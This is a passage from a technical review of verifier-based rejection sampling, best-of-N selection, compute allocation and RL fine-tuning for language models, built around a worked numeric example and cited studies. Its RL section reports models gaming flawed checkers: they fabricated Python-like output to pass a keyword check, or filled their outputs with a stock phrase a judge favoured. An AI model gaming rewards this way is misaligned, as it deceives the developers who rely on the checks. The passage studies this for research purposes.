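Two verifiers with the moderate threshold's rates each accept 21.5% of answers. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both accept the same answer 4.6% of the time, but the formula gives 11.0%. Weaver finds the T and F values that best fit the agreement between all pairs of verifiers. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each answer is correct. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by that verifier's T/F, and each rejection multiplies them by its (1−T)/(1−F).

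Weaver relies on the verifiers making independent mistakes. If two verifiers accept the same wrong answers, they agree more often, and Weaver overestimates their accuracy. Shared mistakes are common among judges. In Iyengar's MATH500 data, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

#### How well the results hold up

Weaver's large gains on MMLU Pro suggest that accuracy on knowledge questions can be improved. Having the generator check its own answers gave no gain there, but the dozens of other models Weaver uses may have learned facts that the generator did not. The multiple-choice format also makes selection easier, because the selector only has to identify the right option among a few.

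The GPQA result is less certain. Iyengar used the scores that Weaver's developers released to pick the highest-scoring answer to each question. With 4 to 64 answers per question, this reached 86–93% accuracy on MATH500 but only about 43% on GPQA, no better than an unchecked answer. A single call to a random judge did better on GPQA, at 46–49%.

The test sets may explain part of the difference, since Iyengar used 646 GPQA questions and the Diamond subset has 198. The method's accuracy on GPQA is also sensitive to its settings. In the developers' own tests, accuracy fell from 72.7% to 52.0% when they used a cut-off of 0.5 for every reward model instead of setting cut-offs with labelled questions. It was also 52.0% when they kept every verifier instead of discarding the extreme ones.

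Running 33 verifiers on every answer takes far more compute than generating the answers. The developers therefore trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's combined score. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy while cutting verification compute by 99.97% and total compute, including generation, by about 97%. They trained it on 80% of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, so its accuracy on other kinds of question is unknown.

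#### Small verifiers with tools

Giving a verifier a tool can help more than making it larger. Kang and colleagues trained small models to imitate two types of larger verifier: process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They then added a filter, in which a small model turns a solution's calculations into a program, runs it and discards the solution if its results differ from the program's.

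The filter improved both types of verifier on MATH500. With 64 solutions per problem, a 1-billion-parameter generative verifier with the filter outperformed an 8-billion-parameter one without it. The program chose the final answer with the highest total score, so agreement between solutions also contributed to these results.

The filter added little compute. A solution averaged 574 tokens and the generative verifier's check 4,431, and the filter's program added 611. The filter helped most with algebra, number theory and probability, where calculation errors are common. Accuracy fell on geometry and on the hardest problems. Kang and colleagues note that the filter cannot restore a correct solution it has rejected, so it can lower T as well as F. For factual questions, they replaced the program with a search of Wikipedia, which gives the verifier knowledge it may lack.

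### Resetting the threshold for a new generator

Iyengar tested whether a new threshold is enough when the developer changes the generator. The test used 19 reward models and MATH500 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 reward models accepted a larger share of the stronger model's wrong answers than of the weaker model's. On coding problems, wrong answers from stronger models also pass unit tests more often.

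Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator, so that the reward model accepted 90% of that generator's correct answers. With these thresholds, 9 of the 19 reward models accepted more of the stronger model's wrong answers than the weaker model's, about what chance would produce. The reward models had given the stronger model's answers higher scores whether they were correct or wrong, but its wrong answers were no harder to separate from its correct ones than the weaker model's were.

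In the running example, suppose a developer switches to a generator with π = 0.5 whose answers all score higher. The old moderate threshold now accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, as the lenient threshold did before. Precision falls from 83.7% to 81.8%, even though the new generator is much better. Raising the threshold to restore T = 0.60 and F = 0.05 gives a precision of 92.3%, with an average of 3.1 draws.

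Resetting the threshold in this way requires labelled answers from the new generator. A developer without labels could instead choose the threshold that accepts the same share of answers as before, here 21.5%. This corrects for a general rise in scores but doesn't account for the generator's improvement, so it makes the verifier stricter than necessary. In the example, T falls to 0.40 and F to 0.03. Precision is slightly higher, at 93.0%, but an accepted answer takes 4.65 draws on average instead of 3.1.

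Iyengar's result covers one pair of generators from the same family on one benchmark. A stronger generator from another family, or one that checks its own work, might give wrong answers that really are harder to detect. Then F would stay high at any given T, and resetting the threshold would not restore the verifier's accuracy.

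## How should a fixed budget be divided?

An operator with a fixed amount of compute can draw more answers, check each answer more times, or move draws from one question to another. The verifier's acceptance threshold also matters, because it determines how many draws it takes to get an accepted answer. The best division depends on the verifier's mistakes and the difficulty of the questions, so a rule that works well on one task can waste much of the compute on another.

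### More draws or more checks

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measured the trade-off for a language model that checks its own answers by reasoning about them before giving a verdict. The model writes S solutions to a problem and checks each one V times. The program averages the verdicts on each solution and returns the solution with the highest average. If a check uses λ times as many tokens as a solution, the total compute, in units of one solution, is

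B = S(1 + λV).

One experiment tested Llama-3.1-8B on MATH problems, with up to 128 solutions per problem and 128 checks per solution. Power laws were fitted to the combinations that solved the most problems at each compute budget B. The best number of solutions grew as B^0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grew as B^0.39. With ten times the compute, a user would therefore draw 3.7 times as many solutions and run 2.5 times as many checks on each.

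The exponents for solutions and checks were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B. Solutions should grow faster than checks for all three models, but the growth rates differ substantially. Based on these exponents, 100 times the compute should go with 14 times as many solutions for Llama-3.1-8B and 32 times as many for Qwen-2.5-7B.

At small budgets, checks of this kind gave lower accuracy than majority voting for the same compute. Llama-3.1-8B with a verifier needed eight times the compute of majority voting to match its accuracy, and 128 times to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, needed four times the compute to match voting on AIME 2025. Better checks reduce the compute needed. A version of Llama-3.1-8B that Singhi and colleagues fine-tuned for verification matched the prompted version's accuracy with up to 16 times less compute.

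A small verifier avoids most of the trade-off between generating answers and scoring them, because it leaves nearly the whole budget for generation. Montgomery and colleagues compared ways of using their 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on 32 answers to each AIME 2025 problem. A single answer was right 51.9% of the time, the highest-scoring answer 60.8% and the most common answer 66.6%. Adding up the scores for each distinct answer and choosing the one with the highest total gave 68.8%.

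Combinations of votes and scores also outperformed the 32-billion-parameter reasoning verifier when the budget was at most the compute needed to generate about 35 answers. At larger budgets, generating more answers helped little, and the reasoning verifier did better. These combinations need answers that a program can match, such as numbers, so they can't be applied directly to essays or software patches.

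### When more checks lower precision

Repeating a check helps most when its mistakes are independent. Suppose the verifier in the running example checks each answer three times at the moderate threshold, and the program accepts an answer that passes at least two checks. If every correct answer has a 60% chance of passing each check and every wrong one has a 5% chance, T rises to 0.648 and F falls to 0.007. Precision rises from 83.7% to 97.5%, and an accepted answer takes 5.0 draws on average instead of 4.65.

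When the mistakes are not independent, extra checks may change nothing or even lower precision. Let T_k and F_k be the shares of correct and wrong answers that a majority of k checks accepts. Precision on a question depends on the ratio of T to F, so Iyengar derives that k checks give lower precision than one exactly when

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1.

In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers are persuasive and pass 75% of checks, while the others pass 5%, so a single check accepts 47% of wrong answers. The majority of a very large number of checks accepts all the persuasive wrong answers and none of the others, which raises F, the share of wrong answers accepted, to 60%. If 90% of correct answers always pass and the rest never do, T, the share of correct answers accepted, stays at 90%. When 40% of all answers are correct (π = 0.4), precision falls from 56% to 50%.

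Precision can rise even when F rises, if T rises enough. If every correct answer instead passes 60% of checks, a majority vote over many checks accepts all the correct answers, and T rises from 60% to 100%. Precision then rises from 46% to 53%, despite the same increase in F as before.

Iyengar tested the condition on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using the pool of eight judges described earlier. The table compares the majority vote of nine calls, each to a randomly picked judge, with a single call.

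| | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of wrong answers accepted | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Change in the share of correct answers accepted | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Questions on which nine calls lowered precision | 61% | at most 14% |
| Change in success with 4 answers per question | between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +1.2 points |
| Change in success with 16 answers per question | between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +3.3 points |
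| Change in success with 64 answers per question | between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +4.8 points |

On MATH500, the extra calls did not help because a majority of the judges accepted many of the wrong answers, so asking again mostly repeated the mistake. On GPQA, the judges' mistakes were less consistent, so a majority vote could correct them.

The gains on GPQA were measured with equal numbers of answers, but nine judge calls per answer take far more compute than one. Iyengar also compared equal budgets, counting each judge call as one generation. On GPQA, always using nine calls per answer gave accuracy 3.8 points below the best division in hindsight, and always using one call gave accuracy 2.6 points below it. On MATH500, the gaps were 1.7 points with nine calls and 0.1 points with one.

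Using judges from different developers does not guarantee independent mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on three sets of language questions, such as whether one sentence contradicts another. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

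k / (1 + (k−1)φ).

On the main set φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Five judges were equivalent to 2.0, and adding more similar judges could not raise this above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On the other two sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Many of these questions are ambiguous even to people, so some of the shared errors may reflect disputed labels. But Kohli found about the same number of effective votes, 2.0, when the judges chose the better of two responses. Weighting the judges by accuracy recovered at most 11% of the difference between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

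### How strict to be

The best threshold rises with the number of draws available. In the running example, a system that abstains when it reaches its cap succeeds most often with these settings:

| Draws allowed | Best threshold | Success at the lowest number of draws in the row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 30.0% |
| 2–5 | Lenient | 42.9% |
| 6–39 | Moderate | 64.1% |
| 40 or more | Strict | 84.0% |

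With many draws, some answer will almost certainly pass, so the system can afford to reject more.

Iyengar found the same pattern in the stored SWE-bench Verified runs, where filtering a single attempt lowered the share of tasks solved. A lenient threshold worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one with four or more. Using a fixed threshold of 0.5 lowered the share solved by an average of 2.6 percentage points compared with the best choice for each number of attempts.

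With two or more attempts, returning the highest-scoring patch beat every threshold, and with 16 attempts it beat the best threshold by 4.4 points. The comparison counted a task as failed if no patch passed the threshold. A system that returned its highest-scoring patch in that case would not automatically fail the task.

#### Setting the threshold from the price of a draw

If the operator can choose how much compute to use, the threshold depends on how much compute each draw takes. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats sampling as a version of the Pandora's box problem from economics, in which a person pays to open boxes containing random rewards and may keep the best reward found. When every box has the same known distribution of rewards, the best strategy is to stop at the first reward that reaches a level τ. This is the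 level at which opening one more box would improve the best reward so far, on average, by exactly the price of the box.

For right-or-wrong questions, the reward is the probability that an answer with a given score is correct. Applied to the running example, the rule gives the following thresholds, if a wrong answer is worth nothing but does no harm:

| Price of a draw, relative to the value of a correct answer | Best policy |
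|---|---|
| Above 30% | Do not draw |
| 25–30% | Accept the first answer |
| 8–25% | Lenient |
| 0.6–8% | Moderate |
| Below 0.6% | Strict |

Each boundary except the first is the accuracy gain per extra draw between two neighbouring thresholds. If a correct answer is worth a dollar and a draw with its check costs a cent, the moderate threshold is best. If a correct answer is worth five dollars and the cost per draw is the same, the strict threshold is worth its extra draws.

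The distribution of scores is usually unknown and differs between prompts, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate the stopping level as the scores arrive. On two sets of instruction-following prompts, their method matched the average reward of best-of-N with 15–35% fewer generations. The reward was the reward model's score, so the experiments show a saving in compute but not a gain in accuracy.

If the distribution of verifier scores is known, sampling can stop at the first answer that scores above a set threshold. With the right threshold, this gives answers with the same average rank as best-of-N but takes only (N+1)/2 draws on average, or 8.5 instead of 16 when N is 16. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) derives this saving but warns that it requires drawing answers one at a time. The draw count does not include the extra waiting time.

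### Choosing from a small labelled pilot

Iyengar proposes a planner, called SPLIT, that makes these choices from a small trial on questions with known answers. It works as follows:

1. Draw several answers to each pilot question, typically 8 to 64, and record which are correct and what the verifier says about each.
2. Estimate how π varies across questions, how often the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers, and how often repeated checks agree. If there are several generators, also estimate how often they fail on the same questions.
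3. Use the formula for success under a cap to predict the result of every affordable combination of generator, number of draws, number of checks and threshold.
4. Use the combination with the highest prediction on new questions.

Iyengar calibrated the planner on half the questions in each test set and tested it on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each method fell below the best combination in hindsight, averaged over several budgets. One column shows a method adapted from the exponents of Singhi and colleagues, who did not design them for choosing between generators.

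| Task and verifier | Planner | Adapted exponents | Another fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | 11.95 | 12.35 (strongest model) |
| CodeContests, simulated verifier | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.99 (strongest model) |
| CodeContests, public tests | 0.62 | not tested | 0.94 (strongest model) |
| MATH500, language-model judges | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 (one judge call) |
| GPQA, language-model judges | 0.02 | 1.20 | 2.58 (one judge call) |
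| SWE-bench Verified, patch judge | 0.33 | not tested | 2.62 (threshold of 0.5) |

The large losses on MATH come from small budgets. One answer from the 70-billion-parameter model takes about as much compute as eight or nine from the 8-billion-parameter model, so a budget of four small-model answers was too small for either fixed rule to produce an answer. With the same budget, the planner drew three answers from the small model and solved 36% of the problems.

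Simple rules sometimes did as well as the planner or better. The adapted exponents slightly beat it in two rows of the table. On CodeContests with public tests, the planner's lead over the strongest model was too small to rule out chance. When tokens cost the same from every model, always using the strongest model beat the planner by about half a point.

The planner can succeed even when its forecasts are inaccurate. On MATH, its largest error in predicting a combination's success averaged 11.1 points, but most of the error was common to all the combinations and did not change their ranking. Errors that affect some combinations more than others cause bad choices. On SWE-bench Verified, a version of the planner that used the same T for every task chose too strict a threshold for 16 attempts, and its average loss rose from 0.33 points to 2.36.

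Fitting a power law to the pilot's success curve was sometimes better for forecasting results at much larger numbers of draws. The table gives each method's average error in percentage points.

| Forecast | Planner's formula | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| Success with a simulated verifier | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Success on CodeContests with public tests | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Success on SWE-bench Verified with a threshold | 2.7 | 6.7 |
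| Success on SWE-bench Verified with the highest-scoring patch | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Coverage on MATH and CodeContests | 3.3 | 2.6 |

With an imperfect verifier, a power law fits the success rate poorly because it keeps predicting growth after the rate has levelled off. It fits coverage better because coverage does keep growing.

The budgets in these tests do not include the pilot. A pilot of 32 answers to each of 250 questions takes 8,000 draws, which is easy to justify for a system that will answer millions of questions but not for one that will answer a thousand. The pilot must also resemble later use. When Iyengar forecast the coverage of 175 software agents from the oldest few, every method badly underestimated it, because the newer agents were much stronger.

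### Which question to attempt next

Stopping at the first acceptance frees draws for other questions. In Iyengar's CodeContests simulations, this saved 5–25% of the budget with almost no change in success. The next table shows the results of using these savings on problems that still had no accepted answer. One unit of budget is one answer from Llama-3-8B.

| Budget per problem | Fixed plan | Savings pooled | Savings pooled, with re-planning |
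|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.90% | 2.98% | 3.16% |
| 16 | 7.14% | 7.16% | 7.82% |
| 64 | 11.04% | 11.68% | 11.61% |
| 256 | 15.31% | 16.03% | 16.03% |

With re-planning, the program updates its estimate of each problem's difficulty after every rejection, then picks the problem and generator with the best chance of a correct acceptance per unit of compute. This raised success by 0.56 points on average. Most of that gain came from pooling. The gain is small because the generators never solve most of these problems.

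#### The value of another attempt

Bae surveyed 221 papers on dividing compute between questions and found at least 13 that give the hardest questions the most attempts. This rule works poorly when the model has almost no chance of solving many of the questions.

Suppose the operator must fix the number of attempts in advance, and each attempt at a question succeeds with probability π. If the question already has k attempts, one more helps only if the first k fail and the new one succeeds, which has probability π(1−π)^k. This probability is highest at π = 1/(k+1) and lower for both easier and harder questions.

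| Attempts already assigned | π = 0.02 | π = 0.1 | π = 0.3 | π = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.800 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.066 | 0.072 | 0.001 |
| 16 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |

The best way to divide a fixed budget is to give each new attempt to the question where it helps most. Medium-difficulty questions then get the most attempts, and nearly hopeless ones get none until the budget is large.

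Bae compared this optimum with the published rules, giving each method the true values of π and an average of 16 attempts per question. On MATH with Llama-3-8B, whose π averages 0.27, the best published rule achieved half of the possible gain over equal division. With Pythia-1.4B, an older model whose π averages 0.013, it achieved none of that gain. The rule suits large budgets and easy questions, where almost every question is worth several attempts and only the harder ones need more.

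#### Using past results

With a verifier, the program can choose the next question after each verdict. It should attempt the unsolved question with the highest current chance of success, and each rejection lowers that question's chance. If nothing distinguishes the questions at the start, the best choice is always the unsolved question with the fewest rejections, so the program takes the unsolved questions in turn, a policy called round-robin.

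Better results require information about individual questions. Bae initially estimated each π from a related model's success rates on the same questions. The program then used Thompson sampling, which draws a random value of π for each question from the current estimate, attempts the question with the highest value, and updates the estimate after the verdict. Because the draws are random, questions with uncertain estimates are still attempted occasionally.

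On the hardest set, MATH with Pythia-1.4B, this raised the share of problems solved from 14% to 27%, with an average of 16 attempts per problem and a perfect verifier. Two other standard policies gained about as much from the same estimates, and none of the three gained anything worthwhile without them. The gains were smaller on CodeContests with Llama-3-8B (4 points) and on MiniF2F, a set of formal proofs (2 points).

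The quality of the estimates matters more than the choice of policy. When Bae added noise to the estimates on the Pythia problems, the gain shrank steadily and disappeared once their rank correlation with the true success rates fell to 0.3–0.4. A related model's record had a correlation of 0.69–0.93 on the hard sets. Difficulty ratings by strong language models reached only 0.36–0.40 for the Pythia models and raised the share of solved problems by at most 1.7 points, apparently because the text of a problem does not show what a weak model will get wrong.

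Using past results to allocate attempts can reduce the number of questions solved when most are easy. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 91% with round-robin allocation and 4.2 percentage points fewer with Thompson sampling, which withheld attempts from a few hard but solvable questions. Mixing each question's estimate with the average over all questions removed this loss in later runs.

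#### The effect of false acceptances

The gain from choosing questions well nearly disappears if the verifier accepts even a small share of wrong answers. For Pythia-1.4B on MATH, Bae measured the following gains over round-robin:

| Share of wrong answers accepted | Gain in problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11.1 points |
| 1% | 10.1 points |
| 2% | 6.7 points |
| 5% | 0.6 points |

Rejecting 20% of correct answers did not reduce the informed policy's gain over round-robin. False acceptances do reduce it, because accepting a wrong answer to a hopeless question removes that question from the pool. Round-robin then spends its remaining draws on solvable questions and catches up with the informed policy.

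In Bae's model, the advantage disappears once the budget is large enough to get an accepted answer to every question. This happens when the average number of draws per question reaches the average of 1/s. For the mixed test set in the section on unequal difficulty, that average is 11.3 draws at the moderate threshold. With a budget of 12 draws per question, the order of draws would make no difference unless the program was set to abandon some questions.

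On hard MATH500 problems, using past results to divide a budget averaging two attempts per problem raised the share solved by 2.5 percentage points with a perfect verifier, but by only 1.1–1.7 points with the Qwen process reward model. On hard GPQA questions, past results correlated only weakly with true success rates (rank correlation 0.22), and using them lowered the share solved by 2.7 points even with a perfect verifier.

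### A worked plan

Suppose an operator has 1,000 questions and enough compute for 5,700 generations. Half the questions have π = 0.6 and the rest are hopeless, as in the mixed test set, but the operator does not know this. The verifier is the one from the running example, and a check takes a tenth of the compute of a generation. A wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, and abstaining does neither.

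The operator starts with a pilot of 20 answers to each of 50 similar questions with known answers, and checks every answer three times. This uses as much compute as 1,300 generations and leaves enough for 4,000 draws with one check each. About 700 of the pilot answers are wrong, of which about 35 pass the moderate threshold and 7 the strict one. These counts give a usable estimate of F at the moderate threshold, a rough estimate at the strict threshold, and almost no information about F at the very strict threshold.

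The three checks show whether a majority vote is worthwhile. If their mistakes were independent, the operator could check every answer three times, draw up to four answers per question, and get 428 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If the pilot instead showed that the verifier nearly always repeats its first verdict, one check per answer would be enough.

The operator next uses the pilot to compare thresholds and caps. Four draws per question at the moderate threshold, without pooling, would give 404 right answers and 115 wrong ones and leave about a quarter of the draws unused. Pooling the unused draws would allow up to six per question, but the extra answers would be wrong almost as often as right. A cap of five scores best by a small margin.

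An older model has already attempted the same questions, including those in the pilot. Suppose the operator uses its record to flag unpromising questions, and this flags 80% of the hopeless ones and 10% of the solvable ones. The operator then starts with the other 550 questions, of which 450 are solvable. Because most of these are solvable, it is worth making up to eight draws on each, and a ninth would only just break even.

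| Plan at the moderate threshold | Draws used | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four draws per question | 2,976 | 404 | 115 | 289 |
| Up to five draws per question | 3,457 | 430 | 137 | 293 |
| Up to six draws per question | 3,890 | 447 | 157 | 290 |
| Up to eight draws on the promising questions only | 1,832 | 417 | 57 | 360 |

The last plan leaves more than half of the draws unused. The operator should not use them on the 450 unpromising questions, because even an answer to those questions accepted on the first draw would be correct only 46% of the time.

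A stricter threshold is a better use of the draws if wrong answers do more harm. With the strict threshold and up to 11 draws on each promising question, the program uses 3,830 draws and returns 334 right answers and 22 wrong ones. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, this plan scores lower than the moderate threshold. If each wrong answer cancels four, it scores 248, compared with 211 for the moderate threshold at its best cap of five draws per question.

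## Can training replace the repeated sampling?

Rejection sampling discards answers on every question. A developer could instead train the generator so that its first answer is usually one the verifier would accept. The standard method is reinforcement learning (RL), which samples answers from the generator, gives each one a reward, and adjusts the generator to make highly rewarded answers more likely.

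### The optimum of reinforcement learning

Dorner and colleagues consider RL on a single question, with a reward r of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. A penalty discourages the model from moving away from the original generator. If p is the generator's distribution over answers and q is the trained model's, training maximizes

E_q[r(X)] − β·KL(q‖p),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. Let q*(x) = p(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective can then be rewritten as β·log Z − β·KL(q‖q*), which is largest when q = q*.

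Since r is either 0 or 1, Z = s·exp(1/β) + (1−s), where s is the original acceptance rate. As β approaches zero, the probability of each accepted answer approaches p(x)/s and that of each rejected answer approaches 0. This limit is the distribution that rejection sampling draws from. Dorner and colleagues state this result as Proposition 4.

For the running example at the moderate threshold, the formula gives:

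| Penalty β | Share of answers the verifier accepts | Accuracy of one draw |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.5% | 0.300 |
| 1 | 42.7% | 0.445 |
| 0.5 | 66.9% | 0.611 |
| 0.25 | 93.7% | 0.794 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 0.837 |

Even a tiny penalty matters, because with β at zero, any model that gives only accepted answers earns the full reward, including one that always returns the same wrongly accepted answer. Among these models, a small penalty favours the one closest to the generator, which keeps the accepted answers in their original proportions.

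In the limit, the trained model's accuracy equals the precision of rejection sampling, so the verifier's false positives limit both methods. Raising the threshold before training helps only up to the ceiling that rejection sampling and best-of-N share. Dorner and colleagues suggest that this ceiling may reflect a more fundamental limit on how much an imperfect verifier can help.

The result assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that the verifier and threshold stay fixed. It also covers only one question, whereas developers train on many questions and then use the model on new ones.

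### Random errors and repeatable errors

Proposition 4 also assumes that the verifier gives an answer the same score every time it checks it. If its errors were random, training could do better than rejection sampling. Suppose each check in the running example accepts any correct answer with probability 0.60 and any wrong one with probability 0.05, independently of earlier checks. The average reward is 0.60 for every correct answer and 0.05 for every wrong one, and the optimum multiplies the odds of being correct by exp(0.55/β). With β = 0.1, accuracy is 99%. Rejection sampling with one check per answer remains at 83.7%, because it does not average the errors over many checks.

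In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for GRPO, a common RL method that draws several answers per question and favours those with above-average rewards. In their mathematical model, random errors slow training, but the share of wrong answers still falls towards zero if T is larger than F. If F is larger, wrong answers come to dominate. Their experiments on Python programming showed the same reversal.

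Learned verifiers often repeat their mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on decimal arithmetic and added errors to an exact checker. When the checker also accepted wrong answers close to the true one, F rose to nearly 1 by about step 50 and accuracy levelled off below its usual value. Proposition 4 predicts this rise in F, because the only wrong answers left at the optimum are ones the verifier accepts.

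Another of their experiments did not match the theory. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that the resulting accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training with an exact checker. Accuracy can collapse like this even if the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start. The exact optimum would keep those answers rare relative to the accepted correct ones, but actual training can make a whole style of answer more common.

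Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a verifier's mistakes depends less on how often it makes them than on whether the model can learn to trigger them. In one study they cover, a language-model judge tended to accept answers that began with a stock reasoning phrase. After training against that judge, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:".

Not every repeatable error grows in this way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined RL on programming tasks whose tests accepted some wrong programs. The share of false positives stayed flat in two model families and fell in a third. Rejection sampling avoids the risk of growth because the generator does not change, so it cannot learn to exploit the verifier.

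### Fine-tuning on accepted answers

A simpler way to train is to draw answers, keep the accepted ones and fine-tune the generator to reproduce them. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, one round would make the generator match the rejection-sampled distribution. In practice, developers repeat the process, drawing new answers from the updated model each time. This method is called RAFT, or rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) notes that RAFT can be seen as RL with rewards of 0 and 1, in which rejected answers contribute nothing to the update.

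In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared RAFT with other RL methods on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, the model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems, and a program compared them with the known solutions. They also tested RAFT++, which corrects for changes in the model since it wrote the answers and limits the size of each update. The table shows the accuracy of a single answer, averaged over three mathematics test sets.

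| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce, a basic RL method | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO, which also trains a network to predict rewards | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ came within a percentage point of GRPO on both models, although it learned only from correct answers. It improved faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the model giving less varied answers and exploring fewer new solutions. A change to the update rule that preserved more variety improved RAFT++ late in training.

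In the same study, most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce came from ignoring problems on which all four answers were wrong. Rescaling the rewards made little difference.

These results support the idea that training on accepted answers can achieve much of what RL does. They don't test the effect of false positives, because the checker had access to the true answers.

### Learning with and without a verifier

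Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, are more pessimistic about fine-tuning on correct solutions. They call it "verifier-free", even if a verifier selected the solutions, because the model is trained only to copy examples, without a reward. Their "verifier-based" methods include RL and searching with a verifier when the model is in use.

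Their measure of success depends on speed as well as correctness. A model has a budget of H tokens and earns a point for each token left when it reaches the correct solution. They prove that, with n training examples, the shortfall of any verifier-free method can be of order H/√n, compared with H/n for a simple verifier-based method. If n grows in proportion to H, the gap between the methods grows as √H.

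The proof requires that the original model's correct solutions vary widely in length, and that the model has a reasonable chance of producing one better than average. Fine-tuning on correct solutions copies both slow and fast ones, while a reward for speed favours the fast ones. Proposition 4 has no such reward, so its optimum keeps the generator's original mix of accepted solutions.

In a small test, Setlur and colleagues trained GPT2-xl, an older language model, to produce hidden five-token sequences. RL against a learned verifier outperformed fine-tuning, and the gap widened as the token budget grew. At the largest budgets, RL began to fall short of the best achievable result, probably because the verifier became less accurate and the model exploited the verifier's errors.

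One set of tests on MATH used best-of-N with a learned verifier, not RL, and compared it with fine-tuning Llama models on solutions that contained several failed attempts followed by a correct one. Best-of-N matched the fine-tuned models with about an eighth of the inference compute, or with less than a sixth of the training data. Fine-tuning was 2.1 percentage points better on problems whose solutions varied least, and 4.7 points worse on those whose solutions varied most.

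Xiong and colleagues' results do not directly contradict Setlur and colleagues', because RAFT draws and checks new answers in every iteration, whereas Setlur and colleagues' fine-tuned models copied a fixed set of solutions. The MATH tests are better evidence for keeping a verifier in use than for replacing it with RL.

### Does resampling still help after training?

If training reached the optimum in Proposition 4, resampling with the same verifier and threshold would add nothing, because the verifier would accept every first answer. A stricter threshold could still help. In the running example, 31% of answers from a model trained to the optimum at the moderate threshold would pass the strict one. Resampling would raise the model's accuracy from 83.7% to 89.6% with an average of 3.2 draws, compared with 14.9 for the original generator.

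In experiments, trained models also benefit from sampling more answers. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, studied models with 2 to 9 billion parameters after six kinds of training, including GRPO and fine-tuning. Across 32 combinations of model, training method and task, using a reward model to choose the best of 64 answers raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average. The reward model was separate, so it could supply information that training had not. Because the average combines different training methods, it doesn't show how much of the gain remains after RL in particular.

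Training can replace many samples. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training on 180 reasoning problems. The trained model was more likely to find a correct answer in four samples than the original was in 16, and it used 6.6 times fewer tokens.

A base model can overtake its trained version at very large sampling budgets. Dorner and colleagues discuss work by Yue and colleagues (2025) in which reasoning models outperformed their base models with few draws, but the base models did better when both used many draws and a perfect verifier. Exact optimization on each question would not cause this reversal. A likely reason is that training on one set of problems makes some rare but correct solutions to other problems even rarer.

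### When training pays for itself

Suppose training costs as much as K draws and the trained model matches the accuracy of rejection sampling with a single draw. If checking is free, training saves C−1 draws per query, so it pays once the number of queries exceeds

K/(C−1).

At the moderate threshold, C is 4.65, so the trained model saves 3.65 draws per query. If training takes as much compute as one million draws, the savings match it after about 274,000 queries. If checking also takes compute, they match it sooner, because the trained model's answers don't need to be checked.

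| Threshold | Draws saved per query | Break-even if checking is free | Break-even if a check costs a tenth of a draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1.44 | 695,000 queries | 594,000 queries |
| Moderate | 3.65 | 274,000 queries | 243,000 queries |
| Strict | 13.9 | 72,000 queries | 65,000 queries |

One million draws would supply the samples for about 244 iterations of Xiong and colleagues' training. Updating the model takes more compute, and if this doubled the training total, every break-even point would double. The table also assumes the same training compute for every threshold, although a stricter verifier accepts fewer answers to train on.

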